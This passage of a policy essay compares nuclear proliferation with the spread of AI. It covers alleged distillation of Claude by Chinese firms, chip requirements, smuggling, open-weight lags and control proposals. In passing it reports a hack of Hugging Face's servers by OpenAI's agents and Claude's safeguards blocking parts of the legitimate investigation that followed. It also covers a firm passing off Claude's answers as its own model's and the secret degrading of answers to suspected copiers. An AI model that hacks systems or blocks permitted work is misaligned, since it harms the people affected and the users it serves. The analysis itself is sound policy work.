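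In September it gave a larger figure for Alibaba and counts for several other companies. The table combines these with the company's earlier claims, using reports by Freifeld, Fortune, Infobae and Reuters (published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026).

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Reported in February 2026 | over 16 million |
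| Alibaba, in the June letter | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba, in the September report | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million |
| Z.AI | June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so the figures should not be added together. If both are right, at least 122 million of the exchanges in the September figure took place after 5 June. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate of 640,000. Either the copying increased sharply, or Anthropic later found older exchanges that it had missed in June. If the copying did increase, the White House memo and the letter to the Senate did little to discourage it.

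Some of the exchanges were ordinary work rather than a source of training data. The agencies say MiniMax also used Claude's programming tool to write its own software, and Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop training systems and research model design. This use may have helped the companies just as much, but it leaked a capability only in the sense that customers Anthropic had tried to exclude used its tool without permission.

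Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed their own customers' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. Some of these conversations contained sensitive information. According to Infobae's summary, Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 requests in ten days and let its customers believe that its own model, Kimi, had answered.

Outsiders cannot check these counts, because only Anthropic has the account records. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want its competitors punished. But the accusation is awkward for a company preparing to sell its shares to the public. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that the accusation makes investors ask whether Anthropic can defend its lead.

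### How China and the companies replied

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. The spokesperson also accused Washington of using security agencies to help private companies and of applying a double standard, saying that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models.

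The ministry's comparison is fair only if the models' terms of use are similar. If a Chinese developer publishes a model and allows others to train on its outputs, an American company can do so without false accounts. The ministry also defended distillation as normal, but that does not amount to denying that the six companies had distilled American models.

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to AP. The companies' accounts would be more useful than the ministry's, because the companies know what data they trained on.

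### How much distillation contributes

The agencies call distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy, and say it makes training a frontier model much faster and cheaper. American officials also say it has limits. Kratsios wrote that the copiers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models but could sell similar ones at a lower price, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

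Both claims could be true, since a company could depend heavily on copied outputs and still remain behind, but neither is a measurement. Measuring how much the copied outputs contribute would require training the same model with and without them and comparing the results. Only the companies could do that with their own models, and they have no reason to publish what they find.

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 150 billion tokens if they averaged 1,000 tokens each, or 1.5 trillion if they averaged 10,000, which is plausible for long programming tasks. Developers now train large models on trillions of tokens of text. For a model trained on 10 trillion, the copied data would add between 1.5% and 15% to the training data.

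That share may understate its value. A developer would use the copied answers late in training, to teach a model to reason, write software or use tools. Good examples of these skills are scarce and expensive to produce. A skilled programmer might take hours to write a worked solution that Claude can write in minutes. Distillation therefore probably saves a company much more on expert work and failed experiments than on ordinary text.

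The agencies also object that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of its distilled data. This makes more sense if they mean the money American companies had spent developing the models DeepSeek learned from, because the price DeepSeek paid for the data would have been small. At RAND's estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens, producing 10 billion tokens would cost at most $50,000. Even if DeepSeek paid ten times that, its total would rise by less than a tenth.

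Distillation cannot entirely replace a company's own research. DeepSeek still had to train a capable base model and run it cheaply, and by analysts' estimates its hardware cost far more than that one training run. A student that only imitates its teacher also has trouble surpassing it. But Bessent's "never" is too strong. A student can learn from several teachers, and the agencies say the Chinese companies tried to take the best capabilities of each American model. A student can also improve after distillation by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check.

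Copying the newest models may be harder. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions only one distillation case involving Claude Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos models. It may be the one Infobae describes, in which Z.AI tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up because the defences were too difficult. The agencies, however, say Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable to train Kimi K3. If the one case was Z.AI's, the agencies either had evidence about Moonshot that Anthropic lacked or were mistaken.

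In its letter, Anthropic warned that distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview. Alibaba's campaign targeted two weaker models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so it would not have copied Mythos directly. It could still have helped Alibaba reach those capabilities sooner by giving the company's own models better reasoning and programming skills to build on.

Anthropic's other main worry is safety. A distilled model, like a stolen one, runs outside the original developer's monitoring, and the new developer decides what it should refuse. But if Claude refuses to explain how to make a biological weapon, the copier does not get that explanation as training data. The general skill that the original developer sells to everyone passes most easily to the copy, and much of it, especially in programming, can be as useful to an attacker as to an honest customer.

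### What a copied model still needs

A company that has distilled a model still needs chips to run it, and how many depends heavily on how many people will use the model. The table gives rough numbers for a model with a trillion parameters. They are based on a common rule of thumb that a model performs two operations per parameter for every token it writes and six for every token it trains on. They are also based on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which they reach only 30% in practice.

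| Task | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Running a single copy for a small group | 13 |
| Training an existing model on 150 billion copied tokens in a month | about 1,200 |
| Writing 1,000 words a day for each of 100 million customers | about 10,000 |
| Training a model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens in three months | about 26,000 |

The real numbers can be several times higher or lower, because many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computing needed, while experiments and peak hours require extra chips. The ratios are more reliable. Training on the copied outputs takes about 1.5% as much computing as the original training, so a company with a good base model can add the copied skills on a fairly small cluster.

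Chip controls can therefore make it expensive for a Chinese company to train frontier models repeatedly or to serve a hundred million people, but they cannot keep 13 chips, which fit in two servers, from a determined criminal group. They also do not limit how many people outside China can use a model once its developer has published the weights. AP reports that Kimi K3 has been gaining users in the United States, where businesses can run such a model on chips they bought legally.

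Distillation weakens chip controls in another way, because the model being copied runs on the American developer's chips. When Moonshot allegedly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's data centres did the computation that Moonshot's own chips would otherwise have done. A company short of chips therefore has more reason to distil than one with plenty. If the United States tightened chip controls without addressing distillation, it would probably encourage more copying.

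Conversely, if American developers stopped all distillation but chips remained easy to get, Chinese companies could use the chips to produce their own training data, by having a model attempt many problems and keeping the solutions that worked. This would take more computing and research, but several of these companies have the engineers to do it.

### Smuggled chips and legal loopholes

Anthropic's letter asked Congress to "close loopholes allowing PRC AI labs to access advanced US chips". Congress can close a loophole by changing the rules, for instance if Chinese companies may legally rent time on chips in another country. Smuggling is already illegal, so stricter rules will not stop it unless someone enforces them.

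Chips are attractive to smuggle because they are valuable for their size and businesses in most countries have ordinary reasons to buy them. A buyer could use much the same methods as Khan's network used for centrifuge parts: a front company to place the order, papers that misstate the final user, and a stop in a third country. The buyer would also avoid Libya's problem of having parts that nobody could assemble, because a finished chip works on arrival for anyone with a suitable data centre.

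The number of chips smuggled matters more than individual cases. A dishonest dealer could probably divert 13 chips without anyone noticing, but diverting 26,000 would require thousands of servers, many shipments and a building with a very large electricity supply. The seller might notice that the supposed customer had no such building, and intelligence services might notice the building where the chips ended up. A company could spread the chips over many small sites, but it would have trouble training a single large model on them.

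Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Police seizures show only the shipments that failed, as with stolen uranium, and the companies that receive the rest have strong reasons to hide them. An analyst might try to estimate how many chips a company used to train its models, but distillation makes that estimate less reliable. A company that seems to have too few chips for a strong model may have used smuggled ones, or it may have trained on another model's outputs, rented computing power or used better algorithms.

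Governments can require exporters to check who will use the chips and to refuse suspicious orders, as under the Dutch catch-all rule for centrifuge parts. Such checks work best on the first sale, because after a chip has changed hands twice, the manufacturer may have no contact with its owner. Inspecting a sample of the declared data centres would show whether the chips were still there, but a foreign government would have to allow the inspections.

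### Detecting and discouraging distillation

The agencies recommend watching for accounts that behave unlike human users, for example by working nonstop. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign generated nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Straits Times. That is about 850 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

Honest businesses also run automated programs day and night, so some false alarms are unavoidable. Suppose a developer has 100,000 business accounts, 100 of which are distilling its model. A test that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 copiers and 999 honest customers, so only about one flagged account in twelve would belong to a copier.

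Developers can also make the answers less useful for training. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists measures from the advisory such as showing less of the model's reasoning, varying its style, or sending suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. Developers could also add controlled noise to the answers, which makes a model harder to copy but can make it less accurate and useful.

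If most accounts flagged for copying are honest, secretly giving them worse answers could lead a hospital or an engineering company to rely on a poor answer without knowing that the developer had weakened it. The agencies say that developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they make such changes, but paying customers need to know too. It would be safer to ask suspected copiers for proof of identity first and to use secret measures only against confirmed ones. Those measures work only until the copier notices, and the agencies say the Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they receive.

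Blocking accounts is simpler, but a blocked company can return through a reseller or move to another American developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts, which could reveal a reseller whose traffic looks normal to each developer alone. Anthropic believes American antitrust rules make sharing harder and, among other requests, has asked Congress to help with it. After the April memo, the White House also planned to tell companies about foreign campaigns and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International.

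Punishment has been mild so far. Lawfare's commentators doubted that the White House plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. Alibaba's American shares fell about 2.7% on the day the letter became public, and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* cites an analyst who expected little damage to Alibaba's reputation. The Pentagon put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies two days before the letter's date, and Alibaba is challenging the listing in court. Heavier penalties might deter a company that sells abroad, but China has threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses distillation as a reason to suppress its AI companies.

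The surest protection is not to sell access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a would-be copier has few accounts to hide among. However, most people who could have used the model for honest work cannot, and Anthropic earns less from it. For a model on general sale, a developer can realistically hope to make copying slower and more expensive. Z.AI moved away from Fable, which suggests that this can work, although the company turned to Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, instead.

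## Where the nuclear and AI cases match and where they differ

The nuclear cases span several decades, while the AI cases all date from 2022 or later. The table compares them on five points. The row on Alibaba relies on Anthropic's figures, and the last row describes chip smuggling in general because nobody has reliable numbers for it.

| Case | What left | Who took or passed it on | How long it went unnoticed | What the receiver still lacked | Whether the holder could recover it |
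|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's theft, 1972–75 | Centrifuge designs and suppliers' names | A subcontractor's employee | Suspicions by 1975, a serious inquiry in 1979 | Parts and practical experience | No |
| Khan's sales, 1987–2003 | Centrifuges, drawings, weapon documents | The head of a state laboratory and his middlemen | Up to 16 years, though spies knew of some sales earlier | Skilled staff and, in Libya, rotors | Some equipment, but not copied designs |
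| Soviet thefts, from 1992 | Grams to kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Mostly workers and servicemen | From less than a day to more than ten years | A buyer, more material and a bomb | Yes, if police found it |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Model weights | Probably someone with approved access | Not long, because the weights appeared online | Only computing power | No |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | Files on Google's chips and data centres | A Google engineer | He copied files for about a year | Chips, money and engineers | Not with certainty |
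| Alibaba and Claude, 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | Customers with false accounts | About seven weeks for the first part | A base model and chips | No |
| Chip smuggling | Finished AI chips | Dealers and front companies | Unknown | A data centre and electricity | Yes, if someone found them |

### Insiders, middlemen and weak penalties

Almost no one in the table broke in. Khan, Ding and most of the Soviet thieves had jobs that gave them access, Meta had approved the researchers who first received LLaMA, and the people who copied Claude opened accounts. Known cases probably overstate the share of insiders, because employers can trace their own staff more easily than they can trace a foreign intelligence service. Even so, defenses aimed only at people without access would have prevented very few of these leaks.

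In both fields, middlemen hid the final customer from the seller. Tahir's company in Dubai did this in the nuclear trade, and resellers did it with access to American AI models. The seller saw an ordinary paying customer and had little reason to ask more questions.

Late discovery had more than one cause. Better alarms might have caught Smirnov and Ding sooner, but they would have made little difference in Khan's case, because several people already suspected him and the authorities mostly failed to act on what they knew.

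Anthropic noticed Alibaba's campaign fairly quickly because every request went through its own servers, which also let it cut off the group that had gained access to Mythos Preview.

Few of the people involved spent long in prison. Khan never served his Dutch sentence, Smirnov got probation, and Ding got a day less than a year. Prosecutors in both fields struggled to prove what was in the minds of the accused, including whether they knew what centrifuge parts were for and what Ding intended while he was copying. Distillation is even harder to punish, since it may not be a crime.

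### Objects and copies

When a worker steals uranium, the stock shrinks, and police who find the material can return it. Copying a file removes nothing, so an inventory will not show a loss, and police who seize one copy cannot know how many others exist.

Both nuclear technology and AI involve physical objects and information that can be copied. Khan's drawings were copies, and the officials who found weapon designs on Swiss computers could not rule out duplicates. AI chips, like uranium, are objects that inspectors can count and confiscate, so experience with uranium is a better guide to chips than to model weights.

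Soviet spies got past the security of the Manhattan Project. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, and that rival teams would stay close behind. His work is one of 43 reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

A thief can copy model weights unnoticed, as Khan could copy centrifuge drawings, and the weights are also the finished product of the most expensive step, as enriched uranium is. No nuclear thief got both advantages at once. Pakistan still needed years of work after Khan copied the drawings, and Smirnov could have sold his 1.5 kg of enriched uranium only once.

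Copying also limits what the authorities can do after model weights are stolen. Undercover police could take uranium off the market by buying it, and the United States bought the whole stock at Ulba. Buying back stolen weights would not take them off the market, because the seller could keep a copy and sell it again.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that governments can notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists crossing borders relatively easily, but can do very little once somebody has released a model openly. They are right about the model. Physical goods give investigators a chance to catch a transfer, but investigators have often missed it. Khan's network shipped centrifuge parts for years, and searchers missed a container even on a ship they had diverted for a search.

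### The time between a leak and its use

Pakistan produced its first highly enriched uranium (HEU) six or seven years after Khan left his Dutch employer. Iran first tested a centrifuge successfully about twelve years after its first purchase, and Libya never enriched uranium. Because of these delays, slow detection did less harm. When the Dutch investigated in 1979, Pakistan still had no HEU, so governments had time to tighten their controls on parts, though they used that time poorly.

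Someone who stole a model's weights and already had enough chips could probably run it within days. If the developer took three years to discover the theft, the model would no longer be among the best by then.

AI models quickly fall behind newer ones, whereas uranium does not become outdated in this way. The sample that police seized in Moldova in 2011 was still bomb-grade some 18 years after its production. But a model that could help a novice make a pathogen when it was new can still do so after better models appear. Older nuclear technology has also remained useful, since Iran's programme started from 1970s centrifuge designs that were good enough to enrich uranium.

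How much less dangerous a leaked model becomes as it ages depends on what defenders do in the meantime. In cybersecurity, they can use the same model, or a better one, to find and fix the weaknesses the leaked model would exploit. They have no equally quick way to protect people against a new biological virus.

### Private owners and government orders

Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero, who conclude that governments don't have the monopoly on AI that they had on nuclear technology. The contrast is less sharp for the parts of nuclear technology that leaked most. Khan worked for a company, FDO, and Dutch companies sold Pakistan 6,200 rotor tubes against their government's wishes.

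A government can also give a private developer orders. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a letter of 12 June 2026 in which the US commerce secretary told Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To avoid compliance problems, the company suspended access for all its customers.

The US government could bar foreigners from an American model with a letter, but it had no such power over Chinese models. RUSI warns that such orders may push other countries towards Chinese open-weight models. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

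Private ownership probably matters more for how much the owner spends on security. A state that loses a nuclear weapon may become its target, so it has a strong reason to pay for guards. A company that loses a model may lose sales, but most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people, so the company is likely to spend less on security than the public would want.

### Lawful spread through open weights

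Much of the spread of AI involves no leak at all, since anyone may lawfully download and run an open-weight model.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. It measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate score of a model's abilities, on which the average gap was 8 points.

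The four-month estimate is not exact and may be too short. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Lags in time and in points need not match, because progress comes in jumps. Individual models' scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, scored 151.6 with a confidence interval of about 148 to 159, which is wider than the 8-point gap.

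*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found that public tests understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If that applied fully to Epoch's estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months.

The gap in hacking ability matters more for security than the average gap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. It did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and as the older Opus 4.5 in longer exercises. That put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, still judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

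It is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking, although Epoch and AISI use different tests. A model that is behind can still be dangerous. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each.

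The developer of an open-weight model, like the victim of a theft, cannot see how people use it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with a recent case in which Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic could ban and report those accounts because it runs the model itself.

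Publishing weights also helps defenders. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked policymakers not to prohibit it, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, investigated a hack of its servers by OpenAI's agents, Claude's safeguards blocked parts of the investigation, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

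Anthropic did not sign the companies' letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubted that open weights would make safeguards easier to develop. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face's experience shows that open models can help a skilled company defend itself, but a hospital may have nobody who knows how to use one.

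### What theft adds to lawful release

Stealing a model may not be worth the trouble if a similar one will be free in a few months, but the thief's lead depends on when the theft happens. By Epoch's average, stealing a model on the day of its release puts the thief about four months ahead of someone who waits. Stealing it two months later gains only about two months, while taking an internal version six months before release gains about ten.

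The estimate also assumes that somebody publishes an equivalent. That depends on a few companies, most of them in China, and they could stop publishing. Alibaba has published the weights of other models, but Epoch AI lists its Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through a paid or hosted service. If the strongest Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, waiting would become a much worse alternative to theft.

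The lag may depend partly on leakage. If distillation from American models helped Chinese developers stay within four months of them, stopping it could widen the gap and make stolen weights more valuable. Developers that prevent distillation would therefore have more reason to protect their weights.

For an intelligence service, stealing a model also has the advantage of secrecy. Everyone can study an open-weight model and prepare for attacks that use it, but a victim that does not know a rival has stolen a model has less reason to prepare.

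A terrorist group gains less from theft than a state does, because it is less able to steal weights and a published model may serve its purpose. This is one reason some proposals for controlling AI focus more on publication than on espionage.

### Controls modelled on nuclear nonproliferation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that named the recipient. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from cameras that reveal tampering. They would also confirm the disposal of old chips so that nobody could secretly resell them.

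Makers can build controls into chips, which gives chips an advantage over uranium and centrifuge parts. A chip could estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals to known points, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. It could also require regular authorisation to keep working. Nobody could have built such a check into the rotor tubes that Pakistan bought. Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that these features would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

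Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep advanced AI from terrorists and small hostile states, but accept that great powers will probably have it. They consider it implausible to secure a developer against a superpower's spies. Trying could mean excluding the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They think that publishing the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction could be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower. They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

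All this depends on dangerous AI continuing to need many chips. In support, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard tests. That is good evidence that reaching the frontier takes many chips, but weaker evidence that a particular dangerous ability does, because the number of chips needed for a fixed level of performance keeps falling. The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb does not fall in the same way. If better algorithms continue to cut the computing needed to a third of the previous year's level, a training run that now takes roughly 26,000 chips will take about 8,700 after one year and fewer than 1,000 after three.

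Chip controls can slow a group that has to train its own model, but not a group that needs only about 13 chips to run a published model. Preventing leakage therefore depends in large part on the ban on publication.

China would have to agree to such a ban, since its companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nunn-Lugar programme as proof that rivals can cooperate on dangerous materials. The United States and Russia both wanted to keep uranium from thieves, but Russia was also short of money and the United States was paying. China can guard its own chips and sees American chip controls as directed against it. Nunn-Lugar is therefore a better precedent for persuading China to keep chips from terrorists than for persuading it to stop publishing models that bring its companies customers.

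Robichaud, in Asterisk, offers some support for starting with imperfect rules, comparing the early Non-Proliferation Treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Governments strengthened the treaty after India's nuclear test in 1974 and again after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in the early 1990s. That took about three decades, and AI rules would have to improve much faster to matter for models that an open-weight developer can match within a year.

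### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, think nonproliferation should not be the main defence against AI risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call it brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls were expensive but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no equivalent for AI, since the main techniques are well known and capable competitors can match frontier models within months.

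They accept that controls may gain a little time, but they worry about what a government would have to do to gain more. It would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps restrict customers' access to closed ones, and license each release. If a technical breakthrough then made training much cheaper, the controls would fail all at once, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared.

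Resilience means making attacks less harmful whoever carries them out and whichever model they use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already recommended this approach to catastrophic risks in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. For hacking, they want governments to pay people who find weaknesses and to help schools, hospitals and power grids test their systems. For biological attacks, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, because an attacker needs more than information.

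The argument holds only if capabilities will spread within months whatever governments do and defenders can prepare in time. The open-weight lag supports the first condition, at least under present rules, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if China also restricted publication.

Nuclear history gives some support to defending a later step. Secrecy did not stop three young physicists at Livermore from producing a credible bomb design by 1967. Controls on material were more useful, because a design is useless without uranium or plutonium. Screening DNA orders follows the same reasoning, since an attacker needs the physical DNA even if he has the instructions. Hacking has fewer physical steps, so resilience to it depends mostly on how quickly people patch their software.

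Kapoor and Narayanan point out that software defenders have coped with powerful tools before. Freely available automated programs have long found software weaknesses on a scale no human could match. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. But Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that early internet attacks caused billions of dollars in damage, and that many institutions are still poorly defended.

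The nuclear regime needed repeated repairs, so the claim that it did not need rebuilding every few years is too generous. Exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India's test. The discovery of Iraq's programme led to stricter inspections, which 140 states had accepted by the time of Robichaud's article in Asterisk, and the exposure of Khan's network led to Resolution 1540. AI would also need such repairs, but more often.

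Their case is weakest on whether governments will do the work. A chip ban requires one government to issue an order, while resilience requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and software companies to do many things competently. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record at this, but reply that it needs to improve anyway. That is true, but it does not protect anyone in the meantime.

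Delay and resilience can also work together. Suppose that hospitals need six months to repair the weaknesses a new closed model could exploit, but a comparable open-weight model appears after four, leaving them exposed for two months. Controls that delayed the open model by two months would protect them, as would finishing the repairs two months sooner. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports a similar worry at AISI, that a shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. A few months' delay is therefore useful if defenders use the time, but the benefit has to justify the restrictions.

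The US government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This example favours opponents of controls because encryption mainly protects people. It is harder to argue against controls on an AI model that can both repair and attack software.

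### Whether the nuclear analogy helps

Hatz finds that, besides looking for policies to copy, scholars use the nuclear comparison to describe strategic problems, to learn what failed, and to make ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. These three uses don't require AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. She thinks critics of the comparison often assume that copying policies is its only purpose.

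Her best example of a warning is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. One study in Hatz's review argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and each gained from limiting further spread. Likewise, China is unlikely to help enforce chip controls if they seem designed to keep it behind, but it might accept limits on terrorists' access that also bind American companies.

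If similarities and differences both provide lessons, as this defence of the analogy holds, it is hard to say what would count against the comparison. A fairer test is whether we can learn more from nuclear history than from other histories. Klyman and Piliero prefer to look at agreements that limit what states do with a technology without trying to contain it. They cite rules that kept American and Soviet warships from dangerous manoeuvres, and the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to hack companies for their intellectual property.

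The ship rules are a promising model for military uses of AI, but the hacking promise is less reassuring. The US government now accuses Chinese companies of taking AI capabilities on an industrial scale through distillation rather than hacking, so a promise to avoid one method may just lead to the use of another. Limits on conduct also do little about terrorists, who do not sign agreements.

A difference in speed is a better objection to the analogy than a difference in scale. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, accepts that both technologies could cause irreversible, worldwide harm, but thinks treaties may be too slow for models that spread cheaply once released. The LLaMA leak supports this concern, since the model's weights were public within weeks after Meta offered them to researchers, while Khan's drawings took more than a decade to reach their first known foreign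 customer.

Klyman and Piliero also say that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civilian and military use, which AI lacks. They count reprocessing among the steps with no peaceful purpose. Yet Britain, France and Russia hold large civilian stocks of separated plutonium, and the centrifuges Khan studied were meant to make fuel for power stations. Inspectors have had to judge what a plant's owner intended as well as what the plant could do, and anyone inspecting a data centre would have the same problem.
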